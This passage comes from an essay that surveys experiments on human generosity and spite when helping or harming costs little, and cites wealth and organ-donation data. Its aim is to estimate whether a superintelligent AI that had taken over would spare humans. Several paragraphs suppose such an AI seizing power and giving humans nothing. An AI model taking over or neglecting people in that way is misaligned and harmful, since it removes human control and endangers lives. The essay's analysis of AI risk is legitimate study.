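and returns cash only if its altruism also outweighs the net benefit of keeping the money. "Altruism" here covers any reason to return a letter, including a sense of duty. The model put it at 0.776 for the rich and 0.850 for the poor, with no statistically significant difference. The benefit of keeping the cash was 1.461 for the poor and close to zero for the rich. On these estimates, the two groups were about equally kind and the poor simply needed the money more.

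The data are consistent with other answers, because the standard error on the difference in altruism was 0.380, about half the size of either estimate. The model also assumes that financial pressure rises at a constant rate after payday. Andreoni and colleagues are more cautious in their 2021 article. After adjusting for payday and distance to a mailbox, they still found a gap of 31 percentage points for transfer cards, and they say their data can't identify the cause.

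Whether the envelope held €5 or €20 also made little difference. The 2017 version interprets this as a sign that people did not return the letters out of concern for Joost's welfare. They may have been following a rule about other people's mail. Similarly, donors in the matching experiments responded to the offer of a match but hardly at all to its size.

Richer people may give more money because they care more or because they need it less. Another way to distinguish these explanations is to ask for something they don't have in abundance, such as time. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* describes a study of 7,722 people in Germany, Poland, Sweden and the United States. Participants with higher status gave more money to a recipient but spent less time on a tedious task to help one. If they had simply been kinder, they should have given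 more of both, so the result fits better with people giving what they can most easily spare.

In surveys, richer people give at least as large a share of their income as others do, although the result depends on whether researchers include people who give nothing. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used large representative samples and found that people of higher social class were more likely to donate and gave a larger percentage of their income. In the American figures in the 2017 letter study, among households that gave anything, those earning under $15,000 gave 3.6% of their income and those earning over $200,000 gave 1.8%. But only 30% of the poorer households gave, compared with 91% of the richer ones, so the averages across all households in each group are roughly 1.1% and 1.6%.

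### The very rich

Income surveys include few billionaires, who more closely resemble an AI with far more than it needs. According to Forbes's 2025 review, which Graphic Online reprinted, the 400 richest Americans have given away $319 billion over their lifetimes, or 4.6% of their wealth, down from 5%. About 40% of them had given away less than 1%, and only eleven had given away 20% or more. The data company Altrata separately estimated that American billionaires gave or pledged about $185 billion over a decade, equal to 3.25% of their combined wealth, as reported by Fortune (2025).

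America's leading philanthropists have given more as they grew richer, but a smaller share of their wealth, which resembles the pattern in the lottery experiment. By the end of 2025, the top 25 had given away $275 billion over their lifetimes, according to The Business Standard's *America’s most generous givers*. That was $34 billion more than a year earlier, but it amounted to 14% of their wealth, the lowest share since 2021. The original signers of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, have grown 166% richer after inflation.

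The very richest people often give an even smaller share. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* reports that Warren Buffett is the only one of the 12 richest Americans to have given away more than 10% of his fortune. Musk's 0.06% still comes to $60 million for every $100 billion of wealth, and is 600,000 times as large as a billionth.

These figures probably understate how much the very rich will eventually give. Forbes counts only money that has reached charitable causes, which leaves out pledges and money still held by foundations (ProPakistani, 2026). The figures also exclude future bequests. In July 2026, a Nobel-winning economist challenged Musk to donate his entire fortune by 2036, and Fortune quoted Musk as replying that he would do "something along these lines".

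A ranking of the richest people is also a biased sample, because giving away a fortune moves a person down the list or off it. Bill Gates dropped from fifth to twelfth in July 2025, which Fortune attributed to his giving. Of the 50 biggest American donors of 2025, only 19 were among the 400 richest Americans, according to Fortune (2026).

Giving is also very uneven. MacKenzie Scott alone gave one-third of the $19.2 billion that America's largest gifts totaled in one year (Lake, 2026). A charity can still raise money because it needs only a few generous donors among many rich people. Humanity would be in a worse position if one AI held all the power, because the average generosity of similar agents would not help if that one gave nothing.

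### If wealth grew without limit

In the Spanish lottery experiment, gifts grew roughly in proportion to the prize raised to the power 0.85, so a prize ten times as large brought a gift about seven times as large. If the same pattern held up to €1 trillion, a person would give away about 1%, or €10 billion. The share would keep shrinking toward zero as wealth grew, but the amount would keep rising and eventually cover any fixed cost.

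By contrast, the line fitted by Larney and colleagues predicts that the share given would fall by about 2.1 standard deviations for a stake a billion times larger. With the spread that Hopp observed, that is a drop of 34 percentage points. Dictators give only 28% on average, so on this extrapolation giving would stop altogether. Neither curve deserves much trust this far beyond the data, since even the $10,000 gift was worth little more than a year's income to the people for whom it meant most.

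The reason rich people give more is probably the better guide. If they give more mainly because they miss the money less, as the letters and the comparison of time with money suggest, then wealth increases giving only in an agent that values each extra dollar less as it grows richer. Levine's linear agent values its last dollar as much as its first, so it would refuse to give up a dollar for someone else to gain one, whether it had $10 or $10 trillion. We can't tell from human evidence whether an AI would value extra resources less as it gained more, and so whether it would give up a share of its wealth for humans or only a fixed amount.

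The evidence also comes almost entirely from comparing different people, or the same people with different windfalls. None of these studies followed individuals as their wealth grew a thousandfold, so we can't tell how much differences in giving arise because wealth changes people and how much because certain kinds of people become rich. Rich donors also still live among others who can praise, tax or sue them, while an AI that had taken over would not.

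Finally, a dictator game offers one recipient and nothing else to spend the money on. Billionaires choose among millions of possible recipients, and most get nothing however much the billionaires give in total. This is why Yudkowsky compares humanity to a stranger hoping for a little of Bernard Arnault's fortune. An AI could likewise devote vast resources to things it cared about and still give nothing to the people on Earth.

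## Do people help when helping costs them nothing?

Even at the lowest prices in the experiments so far, it was unclear whether people who gave nothing cared slightly or not at all. Making help free should distinguish the two. Someone who will receive $4 whatever they choose, and who puts a weight of just 0.0001 on another person's money, has a reason to let that person have more. Someone who reliably refuses must dislike something about the other person's gain. Indifferent people have no reason to prefer either option, and if they pick at random between two options, about half of them will help by chance.

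### Adults

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, gave students in Barcelona and Berkeley a series of choices about money. In one, 26 Berkeley students each decided whether an anonymous stranger would get $4 or $7.50, and received $4 themselves either way. Of these students, 69% chose the larger amount for the stranger.

If all the students who didn't help were indifferent and chose at random, about as many indifferent students must have helped by chance. In that case, 62% of the group were indifferent and only 38% wanted the stranger to have more. If all the students who didn't help chose that on purpose, as many as 69% of the group could have wanted to help. The true figure is probably in between.

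In four other choices where helping was free, another player moved first, and responders said what they would do if that player passed up a particular alternative. In one game, the alternative would have given the first player 750 units of lab money and the responder nothing, so passing it up was a favor. In that game, 94% of responders let the first player have the larger amount. In the other three games, the first player's move had reduced what the responder could get, in one case from 1,000 units to 125. Between 65% and 67% of responders still helped, about the same share as when no one moved first.

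Even a very small cost seemed to put people off. When students had to give up 25 units for a stranger to gain 350, or about 0.07 units for each unit gained, only about half did so. The groups were small, so chance may explain part of the drop from 69%. Whether helping put the stranger ahead mattered more. When helping cost 0.25 units for each unit gained, 73% of one group helped if both people would end up with 600 units, but only 33% of another group helped if the stranger would end up with 700 and the helper with 500.

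In the "generosity game" from *Making the World a Better Place* (Güth, Levati and Ploner, 2009), one student chose a total sum from more than two options, received a fixed €6 of it, and left the rest to another student. A total of €17 gave the recipient €11, and a total of €7 gave the recipient €1. The researchers ran the game with 384 students, varying the possible totals and whether the recipient could veto the result, which left both with nothing. Without a veto, 32 students faced each range of totals.

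| Possible totals | Recipient gets | Chose the largest | Chose the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| €7 to €11 | €1 to €5 | 66% | 0% |
| €13 to €17 | €7 to €11 | 47% | 25% |
| €7 to €17 | €1 to €11 | 47% | 6% |

In the widest range, another 31% chose €12, which gave each person €6. If people had chosen at random, only about 9% would have picked each of the 11 totals, so most of these students evidently had a preference, usually a kind one. In the €13 to €17 range, however, Güth and colleagues could not rule out that people chose at random.

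The top row is closest to the position of a superintelligence, which would remain far richer than any humans it spared. Envy can't explain stinginess there, because even the most generous choice left the recipient with less than the chooser. Yet 11 of the 32 students held back at least €1 they could have given away for free. When recipients had a veto that could cost the student €6, only one of 32 held back that much, so the risk of losing money made students more generous than concern for the recipient alone did.

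### Children

*Children learn to share by age 7-8* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment in which the economist Ernst Fehr and colleagues gave similar choices to 229 children aged 3 to 8. Each child divided sweets with another child seen only in a photograph. In the simplest game, they chose between one sweet for each child and one sweet for themselves alone. Children aged 3 to 6 mostly picked the two options about equally often, while about 80% of those aged 7 and 8 chose one sweet each.

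In a second game, the older children could choose either one sweet each, or one for themselves and two for the other child. About 80% again chose one each, so they weren't simply trying to give others as much as possible. Adults faced the same kind of choice in the Berkeley game, where only 31% withheld the extra money. When sharing meant giving up one of two sweets, 9% of 3- and 4-year-olds and about 45% of 7- and 8-year-olds shared.

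In the first game, where helping took nothing from them, children were 15–20% more likely to choose the fair option if the other child came from their own playgroup or school.

The younger children may have chosen almost at random because they lost track of where the second sweet would go, rather than because they didn't care. In *Preschool Children Fail Primate Prosocial Game Because of Attentional Task Demands*, Burkart and Rueth tested children aged 2 to 5 on games designed for monkeys and apes, and attributed their failure to the attention the games required.

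### Chimpanzees

In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) let 18 chimpanzees choose between two ropes or hoses. Pulling one brought food to the chimpanzee and the same food to a neighbor, and pulling the other brought food only to the chimpanzee. The researchers also offered the choice when the neighboring enclosure was empty, to measure how often the chimpanzees chose the generous option by accident. A chimpanzee that cared about its neighbor should have chosen that option more often when the neighbor was there.

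None of the chimpanzees chose the generous option significantly more often, in the statistical sense, with a neighbor present than alone. The seven in Louisiana chose it 58% of the time with a neighbor and 56% of the time alone. In Texas, the average was 48% in both cases. Their choices depended more on which side or tray held the generous option than on whether anyone would benefit. The Texas chimpanzees were paying attention to their own food, since they chose the option that fed them more than 90% of the time when only one did.

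Keith Jensen and colleagues got a similar result in *What's in it for me?* (2006). Their chimpanzees could pull ropes that brought some food closer and moved other food away, and they showed neither altruism nor spite.

Chimpanzees were more helpful in other experiments. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007), they helped an unfamiliar human about as much as human infants did, with or without a reward. They also used a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee reach food. Chimpanzees seem to help more when asked. In *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, they could remove a peg to send a reward to another chimpanzee, and did so more often when the other was present and actively asking.

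Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, suspected that the chimpanzees simply liked handling the equipment. They gave 13 chimpanzees a peg to release. For six of them, releasing it let another chimpanzee get food out of a box, and for the other seven, it locked the box. Both groups released the peg in more than 80% of the earliest trials and then gradually lost interest. The researchers then let the chimpanzees use the box themselves, and 11 learned how it worked. When they could get the food themselves, those in the first group released the peg 96% of the time, and those in the second never did. But when only another chimpanzee could benefit, both groups rarely released it, with no significant difference between them.

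This experiment is strong evidence against reading every helpful act as care, though it tested so few animals that it could have missed a weak preference. It also doesn't explain why requests made a difference elsewhere. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes a study that gave the same free-choice task to several kinds of subjects. Adult humans helped regardless of their own reward. Seven-year-olds helped only when they got the better reward, and chimpanzees behaved more like the children than like the adults. The children and chimpanzees both helped more after others had helped them.

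### Avoiding information

Many adults help when they know they have the choice, but some would rather not know. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave dictators two options: $6 for themselves and $1 for another person, or $5 each. Of the dictators, 74% chose the equal split, which cost them $1 and gave the recipient $4 more, a price of 25 cents per dollar.

A second group saw only their own payoffs. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case the $6 option was also better for the recipient. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button, for free, but 44% didn't. Among those whose hidden payoffs matched the first version, only about 38% chose the equal split.

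Levine's linear formula can't explain this. With a weight of *a* on the recipient's money, a dictator prefers the equal split when 4*a* is greater than 1. If the two cases are equally likely, finding out which one applies is worth

½ × (4*a* − 1)

to such a dictator, because half the time it changes their choice for the better. Anyone with a weight above 0.25 should therefore click, while anyone with a lower weight would take the $6 either way and has no reason to. The first group's choices imply that about 74% had a weight above 0.25. On this formula they should all have clicked, and all of those in the matching case should have split equally.

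Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment that controlled for other explanations. "Moral wiggle room" usually means features of a situation that blur the connection between what a person does and what happens to someone else, such as information the person can avoid. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, also include uncertainty about whether a person or something else made the decision, and defaults that let someone claim to have missed the chance to help. They propose that wiggle room works by reducing expected guilt and damage to one's image, and by making selfishness seem more socially acceptable.

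The largest recent test is *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025), with 7,978 participants. Dolan (2025) reports in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* that, on average, 60% made the prosocial choice when they knew how it would affect the other person, against 41% when they could avoid finding out. The drop appeared in every country. People more prone to guilt responded more strongly to information about how their choice would affect the other person.

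### Taking money and avoiding requests

A person who gives $1 because they want the recipient to have it should still give it when they are also allowed to take the recipient's money. John List tested this in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007). Both players started with $5, and the dictator received another $5 to divide. In the ordinary version, about 71% of dictators gave something. When they could also take up to $1 from the recipient, 35% gave something, and when they could take up to $5, 10% did. Nicholas Bardsley found a similar drop in giving in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (2008).

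Giving nothing is the meanest option in the ordinary dictator game, but it becomes a moderate choice when dictators can also take money from the other player. They can then keep all their money and still feel restrained. Bardsley instead thinks that dictators give largely because being handed money and asked how much to give makes it obvious what the researchers expect.

Some people will even pay to avoid the choice. In *What you don't know won't hurt me* (2006), Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators leave a $10 game with $9. The recipient then got nothing and never learned about the game. About a third left. They could have stayed and kept $10, or kept $9 and given away $1, so leaving makes no sense for someone who cares only about how much money each person ends up with. When the recipient would never hear about the game anyway, almost nobody left. The dictators who left gave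 up $1 to avoid disappointing the recipient, but the recipient didn't get that money.

Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier found the same thing when they sent fundraisers to houses near Chicago for *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). Some households got a flyer on the door beforehand saying when the fundraiser would visit. The flyer reduced the share who opened the door by 9% to 25%. When it included a "do not disturb" box to check, donations fell by 28% to 42%, mostly because fewer people gave small amounts. One would expect small gifts from weakly prosocial people, and many of these seem to have come from people who would rather not have been asked.

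### Warm glow and self-image

Economists have two main ways to describe giving that isn't only about the recipient. One is warm glow, which might explain why donors ignored the size of a match. In James Andreoni's theory of warm glow, people get utility from their own gift, as well as from what they keep and the total the cause receives. The other is self-image theory, in which people want to think of themselves as decent and help when refusing would make that difficult.

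Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman isolated warm glow in *An experimental test of warm glow giving* (2008). They told participants that the experimenters would reduce their own contribution to a charity by a dollar for each dollar a participant gave, so the charity would receive the same amount regardless. About 57% of participants still gave, and the average gift was 20% of their money. Some may have misunderstood the rules or wanted to save the experimenters money, so these figures probably overstate warm glow.

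The motives lead to different behavior when conditions change.

| Motive | Nobody is watching | The effects are easy to ignore | The gift changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the recipient | still gives | finds out, then gives | stops |
| Warm glow | still gives | gives if the act still feels generous | still gives |
| Self-image | still gives | often stops | depends on how it feels |
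| Reputation | stops | often stops | gives if others are impressed |

The evidence on whether being watched changes people's behavior is mixed. In *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, Caviola and Faulmüller (2014) argue from several experiments that people mostly pursue their own interest as long as they can appear fair to others and to themselves. But in the 20-country experiment, publishing people's choices made almost no difference. The audience was strangers who saw only pseudonyms, and in *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, Molho (2025) accepts that people who could affect a participant's reputation might have had much more influence.

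Much human kindness would probably survive if nobody were watching, because people also judge themselves. But an agent that helps in order to avoid guilt can avoid it equally well by not noticing the recipient, so this kind of kindness protects recipients only while the agent has to notice them.

### Organ donation

Registering as an organ donor takes a few minutes and requires no material sacrifice, since doctors remove the organs only after death. One donor can save several lives. Even so, in a 1993 Gallup survey, about 85% of Americans approved of organ donation but only 28% had signed a donor card.

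In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries where people had to sign up as organ donors with countries where the law presumed consent unless they objected. Where people had to sign up, about 4% counted as donors in Denmark, 12% in Germany, 17% in Britain and 28% in the Netherlands. Where the law presumed consent, 86% counted as donors in Sweden and at least 98% in Austria, Belgium, France, Hungary, Poland and Portugal. Germans and Austrians surely don't differ this much in how much they care about strangers who need a kidney.

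Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. 42% ended up as donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. If the 79% reflects what people wanted, nearly half of the willing donors failed to opt in when it took only a click. The question was hypothetical, and some people may have treated the default as advice.

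Small obstacles may not fully explain why people fail to register as organ donors. Registering means thinking about one's own death, and some people fear that doctors would try less hard to save a registered donor. Consent rates under presumed consent are also a poor measure of willingness, because they count everyone who never thought about the matter as consenting. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues, in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (2024), found no increase in donations from the dead in five countries that switched to presumed consent. Relatives can often still refuse, and hospitals need staff and procedures to use the organs.

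### Not minding an outcome and acting to bring it about

The students in Berkeley had to mark one option or the other, so the generous choice took no more effort than the selfish one. A potential organ donor can do nothing. Suppose someone values a stranger's benefit at 10 cents and avoiding the effort of filling in a form at 20 cents. They will choose the benefit over nothing when they have to mark an option anyway, but they won't fill in a form just to provide it. They look altruistic in the first case and indifferent in the second, although their preferences are the same.

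Experiments with forced choices therefore show which outcome people prefer, but overstate how often they would act unprompted to produce it. People must also notice an opportunity before they can act on it, and those with a slight preference have little reason to look for one.

A superintelligence wouldn't find forms tedious, though it might neglect a tiny priority for other reasons. Its position would still be closer to the potential donor's than to the Berkeley students', because people would die by default if it expanded its industry without regard for them.

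## Do people harm others when harming is nearly free?

A slightly spiteful dictator and a slightly kind one may both keep all the money in the ordinary dictator game. To tell them apart, researchers have to let people pay to make someone else worse off.

Andreoni and Miller let the 34 students in their fifth session reduce an anonymous classmate's earnings by giving up some of their own. Each student and classmate had a fixed number of tokens, and the student chose what every token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If a student had 10 tokens and the classmate had 130, leaving the value at 10 cents gave the student $1 and the classmate $13. Cutting it to 5 cents took 50 cents from the student and $6.50 from the classmate, so the student paid about 8 cents for each dollar the classmate lost. In general, this price was the student's tokens divided by the classmate's.

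| Student's full payoff | Classmate's full payoff | Price of destroying $1 | Students who cut the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | $1 | $13.00 | 2.9% |
| $11 | $2 | $5.50 | 8.8% |
| $5 | $5 | $1.00 | 5.9% |
| $2 | $11 | $0.18 | 23.5% |
| $1 | $13 | $0.08 | 20.6% |

Students chose the full 10 cents in 88% of cases, and only eight of them ever cut a value. Cuts were more common when harm was cheap, but in both of the cheap cases the student was also much poorer than the classmate. The same ratio of payoffs determines who is poorer and what harm costs, so these students may have been responding to the low price or may have disliked being behind. We can't tell whether a rich student would have paid 8 cents to destroy a poorer classmate's dollar.

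Simple spite doesn't explain their choices very well either. Levine's linear formula predicts that a student with a weight below about −0.08 on the classmate's money would cut the value to zero in the last row, and that anyone else would leave it unchanged. Only one student ever cut it to zero. The seven who cut the value in that row chose 5 cents on average, perhaps to narrow the gap or to protest. Four of the eight also made choices across the experiment that no stable, well-behaved preference could explain.

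### Burning other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, found far more destruction. They put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four at Warwick University, where they first earned money by betting. Two in each group, picked by the alphabetical order of their surnames, received extra money to bet with and a bonus afterwards. These two averaged about £11, and the other two about £6. Everyone could then pay to destroy, or "burn", the other players' money, for 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the group.

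Nobody could gain money by burning other players' money, yet 62.5% of players did it, and the average player lost almost half their earnings. The price of burning had no detectable effect on whether people burned. The amount they burned stayed roughly level up to 10 pence and fell by a little under half at 25 pence, so they spent more of their own money on burning when the price was higher. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to nearly stop the burning. Confusion doesn't explain much of this, because 58% of the players who seemed to understand the rules and had also heard them explained aloud still burned.

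Much of the burning looks like resentment of unfair advantages. Players tended to burn the richest group member's money most. In related experiments reported in Zizzo's *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (2000), about 80% of those who burned or redistributed money similarly took more from richer players. Players who had missed out on the bonus also burned bonus money more heavily than winnings from bets, so they seem to have objected to how others got rich as well as to their being rich.

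That can't explain why the favored players burned money too. One wrote afterwards that the others were obviously going to attack, "So I fried them first". All four players burned at the same time, so anyone who expected to be a victim had a motive to retaliate in advance. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a survey of experiments on destructive behavior, reports that Zizzo later ran a version in which players could burn others' money without any risk that others would burn theirs. People burned less in that version and responded more to the price of burning.

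### When nobody is richer

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed the joy-of-destruction game to remove envy as a motive. Forty students at Tilburg University filled in questionnaires about magazine advertisements for pay. Each was paired with an anonymous partner who could expect to earn the same amount. After each round of questionnaires, each partner could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings for free.

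Students destroyed some of a partner's money in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see exactly what had happened to it. In a second version, a random process also destroyed part of each student's earnings, so students could usually blame bad luck for the damage they did. The rate of destruction rose to 39.4% of decisions and showed no sign of falling over eight rounds. Students who had drawn less paid work in a round were no more destructive than the others, which is evidence against envy as the motive.

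Abbink and Sadrieh thought fear of retaliation had kept destruction low in the open version. Partners there did retaliate immediately, and destruction jumped in the last round, when they no longer could. But *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), by Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann, found a similar difference when people played only once and so could not retaliate. Players paid one unit to destroy five, or 20 cents per dollar destroyed. About 10% did so in the open version, compared with 25.8% when chance might have destroyed the money anyway.

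In the second version, paying caused less harm on average, because some victims would have lost the money anyway. People who only wanted to do damage should therefore have been less willing to pay. But more people paid, which suggests that guilt or shame had held many of them back and that chance gave them an excuse. Dictators who could avoid learning how their choice affected the recipient behaved in much the same way.

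### Striking first

Players with equal earnings have no reason to envy each other, but they may still destroy money because they fear the other player will destroy theirs. In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 56% of those who destroyed money in the hidden version and 86% in the open version expected the other player to do the same. About 11% of all players in the hidden version and 1% in the open version destroyed money without expecting the other player to. Fear may not have motivated everyone who expected an attack, since nasty people may assume that others are nasty too.

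A cleaner test lets only one person do harm. Jeon and Mago describe two such experiments, in which a player could pay to cripple an opponent before the opponent did the same to them. In the first, by Abbink and de Haan (2014), 77.8% attacked when both players could, and nobody did when only one could. In the other, by Simunovic and colleagues (2013), about half attacked when both could, and 4% did when only one could. Most people who had chosen to attack switched to a purely defensive option when the researchers offered one.

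People did more harm in other one-sided games. Kessler and colleagues (2012) reported that 15.5% of players used a one-sided power to destroy. In a 2026 experiment by Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago with over 400 Americans, about 11% reduced a stranger's income when doing so was free, they knew nothing about the stranger, and the stranger could do nothing to them. This experiment is probably the closest match to the free-help experiments. The people who destroyed money could have gained only satisfaction or relief from boredom.

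### Scarcity, outsiders and bad examples

How destructive people are can depend very much on where they live and whom they face. In *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) ran the joy-of-destruction game with herders in southern Namibia who shared grazing land. Players could pay to destroy someone else's money. Jeon and Mago report that 40% did so in the area where grass was scarce and 23.3% where it was more plentiful.

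Fear of attack explains part of this gap, but even among herders who didn't expect to lose any money, 22% in the poorer area destroyed some of another player's money, compared with 7% in the richer area. Herders in both areas had the same ethnicity, language and religion, and the difference in grass came largely from the soil. That makes scarcity a plausible cause, though researchers can't confirm it by randomly assigning people to live with poor grazing.

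The herders also played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), an earlier version of the study, reports that herders in the two areas cooperated about equally, and that those who destroyed money tended to cooperate more than those who didn't. A single weight on other people's welfare can't describe someone who is generous in one game and destructive in the other. The researchers suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, and turn spiteful when only their relative standing is at stake.

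*Social contagion of ethnic hostility* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 327 teenagers from the ethnic majority in eastern Slovakia, in which the victims sometimes belonged to a despised minority. Each teenager had two euros and could spend 20 cents to hurt another player, according to Pacific Standard's *Ethnic Hostility Can Be Contagious*. One of the researchers told Radio Prague International in *Study indicates ethnic hate is contagious* that about 17% chose to do harm after seeing a classmate choose peacefully, and more than 70% did after seeing a classmate choose harm.

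The teenagers treated Roma and non-Roma victims alike after a peaceful example, but their tendency to follow a destructive example was more than twice as strong when the victim was Roma. So a group may seem free of prejudice until someone acts on it. In the 2026 American experiment, revealing the stranger's politics also led both Democrats and Republicans to destroy more, especially Democrats.

People also show less restraint in groups. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that destruction rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to them. Jeon and Mago note that destruction fell when groups had to discuss and justify what they did.

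### How much depends on the price?

The largest review of this research, *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025), pooled 95 studies in which a total of 24,086 participants could reduce others' income without gaining money. On average, participants did so 29% of the time, with a rate of 34% when it was free and 28% when it cost them something. They destroyed about 20% of the income they could have.

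That difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other features of the experiments. It reappeared, at about 6 percentage points, when they looked only at joy-of-destruction and money-burning games. Even in those games, a cost made people destroy money less often but had no clear effect on the total amount destroyed. The researchers could record only whether harm had a cost, not how high the cost was, because the experiments were too different to put on one scale.

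The averages also mix people who were angry, afraid or envious with people who had no such motive. In games built around feuds, for example, players harmed others in about 60% of cases. A preference among journals for dramatic findings doesn't seem to explain the results, since published studies reported less destruction than unpublished ones.

Zizzo and Oswald's lowest price, 2 pence per pound, is still 20 million times a billionth of a pound. But we don't need to extrapolate from it, because some experiments made harm free. Someone who won't harm a stranger when it costs nothing has no evident reason to do it when it costs a billionth of a cent. The rates of free harm, which are low in the one-sided experiments, are therefore a fair guide to what happens as the price approaches zero.

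### What is left after envy and fear?

No experiment has cleanly measured how much each motive contributes to destruction, but comparing experiments with different designs gives a rough estimate. Fear seems to account for more than half of the destruction when both players can attack. Envy and resentment explain much of the rest when some players are richer, but little when earnings are equal. When none of these motives applies, between 0% and about 15% of people still do harm.

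Some of that remainder may be a reaction to the experiment itself. If researchers give bored students a way to destroy money and nothing else to do, a few may use it to see what happens or because they think they are supposed to. Abbink and Sadrieh tried to avoid this by making the choice a small part of a long, tedious job. Jeon and Mago report that Müller and colleagues (2022) found less destruction when players had another activity, and almost none when the researchers described the money as common property. However, Karakostas and colleagues cite a simple experiment that tried to control for the urge to do something and still found people destroying money.

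Hiding people's choices from researchers didn't bring out much more harm in an experiment with 480 people in rural Namibia (Vorlaufer, 2019). It should have if people were restraining themselves to impress the researchers. When the experimenters could identify participants but other players couldn't, 29.8% destroyed money. This fell to 15.8% when participants had to tell the experimenter their choice in person, and to 19.4% when nobody, including the experimenters, could trace the choice.

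A reasonable guess is that about 5% to 10% of people will harm an anonymous stranger for free out of plain nastiness. That is much lower than one might expect from Levine's model. Zizzo and Oswald calculate that, with the mix of altruistic and spiteful types Levine estimated, up to 86% of their players could have burned other players' money. With the types Andreoni and Miller found, at most 34.5% could have, well below the 62.5% who actually did.

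Levine's mix fits the money-burning result better, but the 86% isn't an estimate of how many people are spiteful by nature. In his model, the weight people put on someone else's payoff also depends on how hostile that person seems, so a mild altruist who expects an attack can burn money too. Levine also relied heavily on ultimatum games, where people react to an offer they may resent. They have much less reason to be spiteful toward a stranger who has done nothing to them and can do nothing to them.

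### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a similar formula for when evolution favors helping or harming. W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that natural selection tends to favor an act of help when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the recipient gains, both measured in surviving offspring. Relatedness *r* is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Dividing both sides by *b* gives *r* > *c*/*b*, so selection favors help when relatedness is greater than the ratio of the helper's loss to the recipient's gain. Levine's linear formula gives the same condition, with the weight on the other's welfare in place of relatedness.

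Relatedness can also be negative, because it measures how much more or less likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to share the helper's genes. An animal's relatedness to itself is 1, and its average relatedness to the whole population, itself included, is zero. In a population of *N*, its average relatedness to the others is therefore −1/(*N* − 1), which is −0.1 for 11 animals and about −0.000001 for a million.

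Selection favors harm when

−*r* × *d* > *c*

where *d* is the damage to the victim. In the population of 11, harming a random neighbor pays only if the damage is more than ten times the cost. In the population of a million, it has to be about a million times the cost. Help for distant relatives has a similar limit: for a third cousin, with a relatedness of 1/128, the benefit must be more than 128 times the cost.

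As the cost approaches zero, both limits disappear. Selection then favors helping anyone who is even slightly more related than average and harming anyone who is even slightly less related. But for most pairs of strangers in a large population, relatedness is so close to zero that selection barely favors either helping or harming.

Clear examples of evolved spite are rare and tend to involve animals with little to lose. In some parasitic wasps, many larvae grow inside one caterpillar, and some become soldiers that never reproduce. The soldiers kill less closely related larvae, which leaves more food for their close relatives. Biologists disagree about whether to call this spite or indirect help for kin.

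The rule describes what selection favors over many generations, and people in laboratory experiments aren't calculating relatedness. We also can't use it to predict whether an AI would be slightly kind or slightly spiteful, because an AI gets its preferences from training and has no relatives in the rule's sense.

### Free help and free harm

When it costs them nothing, people seem to help others far more often than they harm them. In Charness and Rabin's Berkeley experiment, between 38% and 69% of students wanted a stranger to have more money when it cost them nothing. In the one-sided harm experiments, between 0% and 15.5% of people did harm. On these figures, people who want a stranger to be better off outnumber those who want the stranger worse off by at least two to one, and probably by more. The comparison is rough because different people played different games.

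But 31% of the Berkeley students left the stranger with $4 instead of $7.50, while only about 11% of the Americans in the 2026 experiment reduced a stranger's income for free. In both cases a stranger ends up with less money and nobody gains. The rates probably differ because indifferent students in Berkeley had to pick an option, and some picked the worse one by chance, while indifferent people can do nothing when harm requires a separate act. Others may be reluctant to do damage even though they feel no need to provide a benefit.

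This evidence all concerns small amounts of money, and someone who would destroy a stranger's dollar for fun wouldn't necessarily hurt the stranger physically. The low average is also less reassuring when several agents can each do harm. If each of ten agents had an independent 11% chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one would is about 69%.

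## How have powerful humans treated weaker beings that were cheap to spare?

The experiments involved small sums and people of roughly equal power. Humanity's treatment of animals, poor foreigners and isolated tribes involves higher stakes and much weaker recipients. Paul Christiano thinks this history is a reason for some hope. In an exchange with Nate Soares, he argued that humanity would collectively devote much more than a millionth of its resources to helping whatever weak agents exist get what they themselves want, which wouldn't include keeping cows because they look nice in a field.

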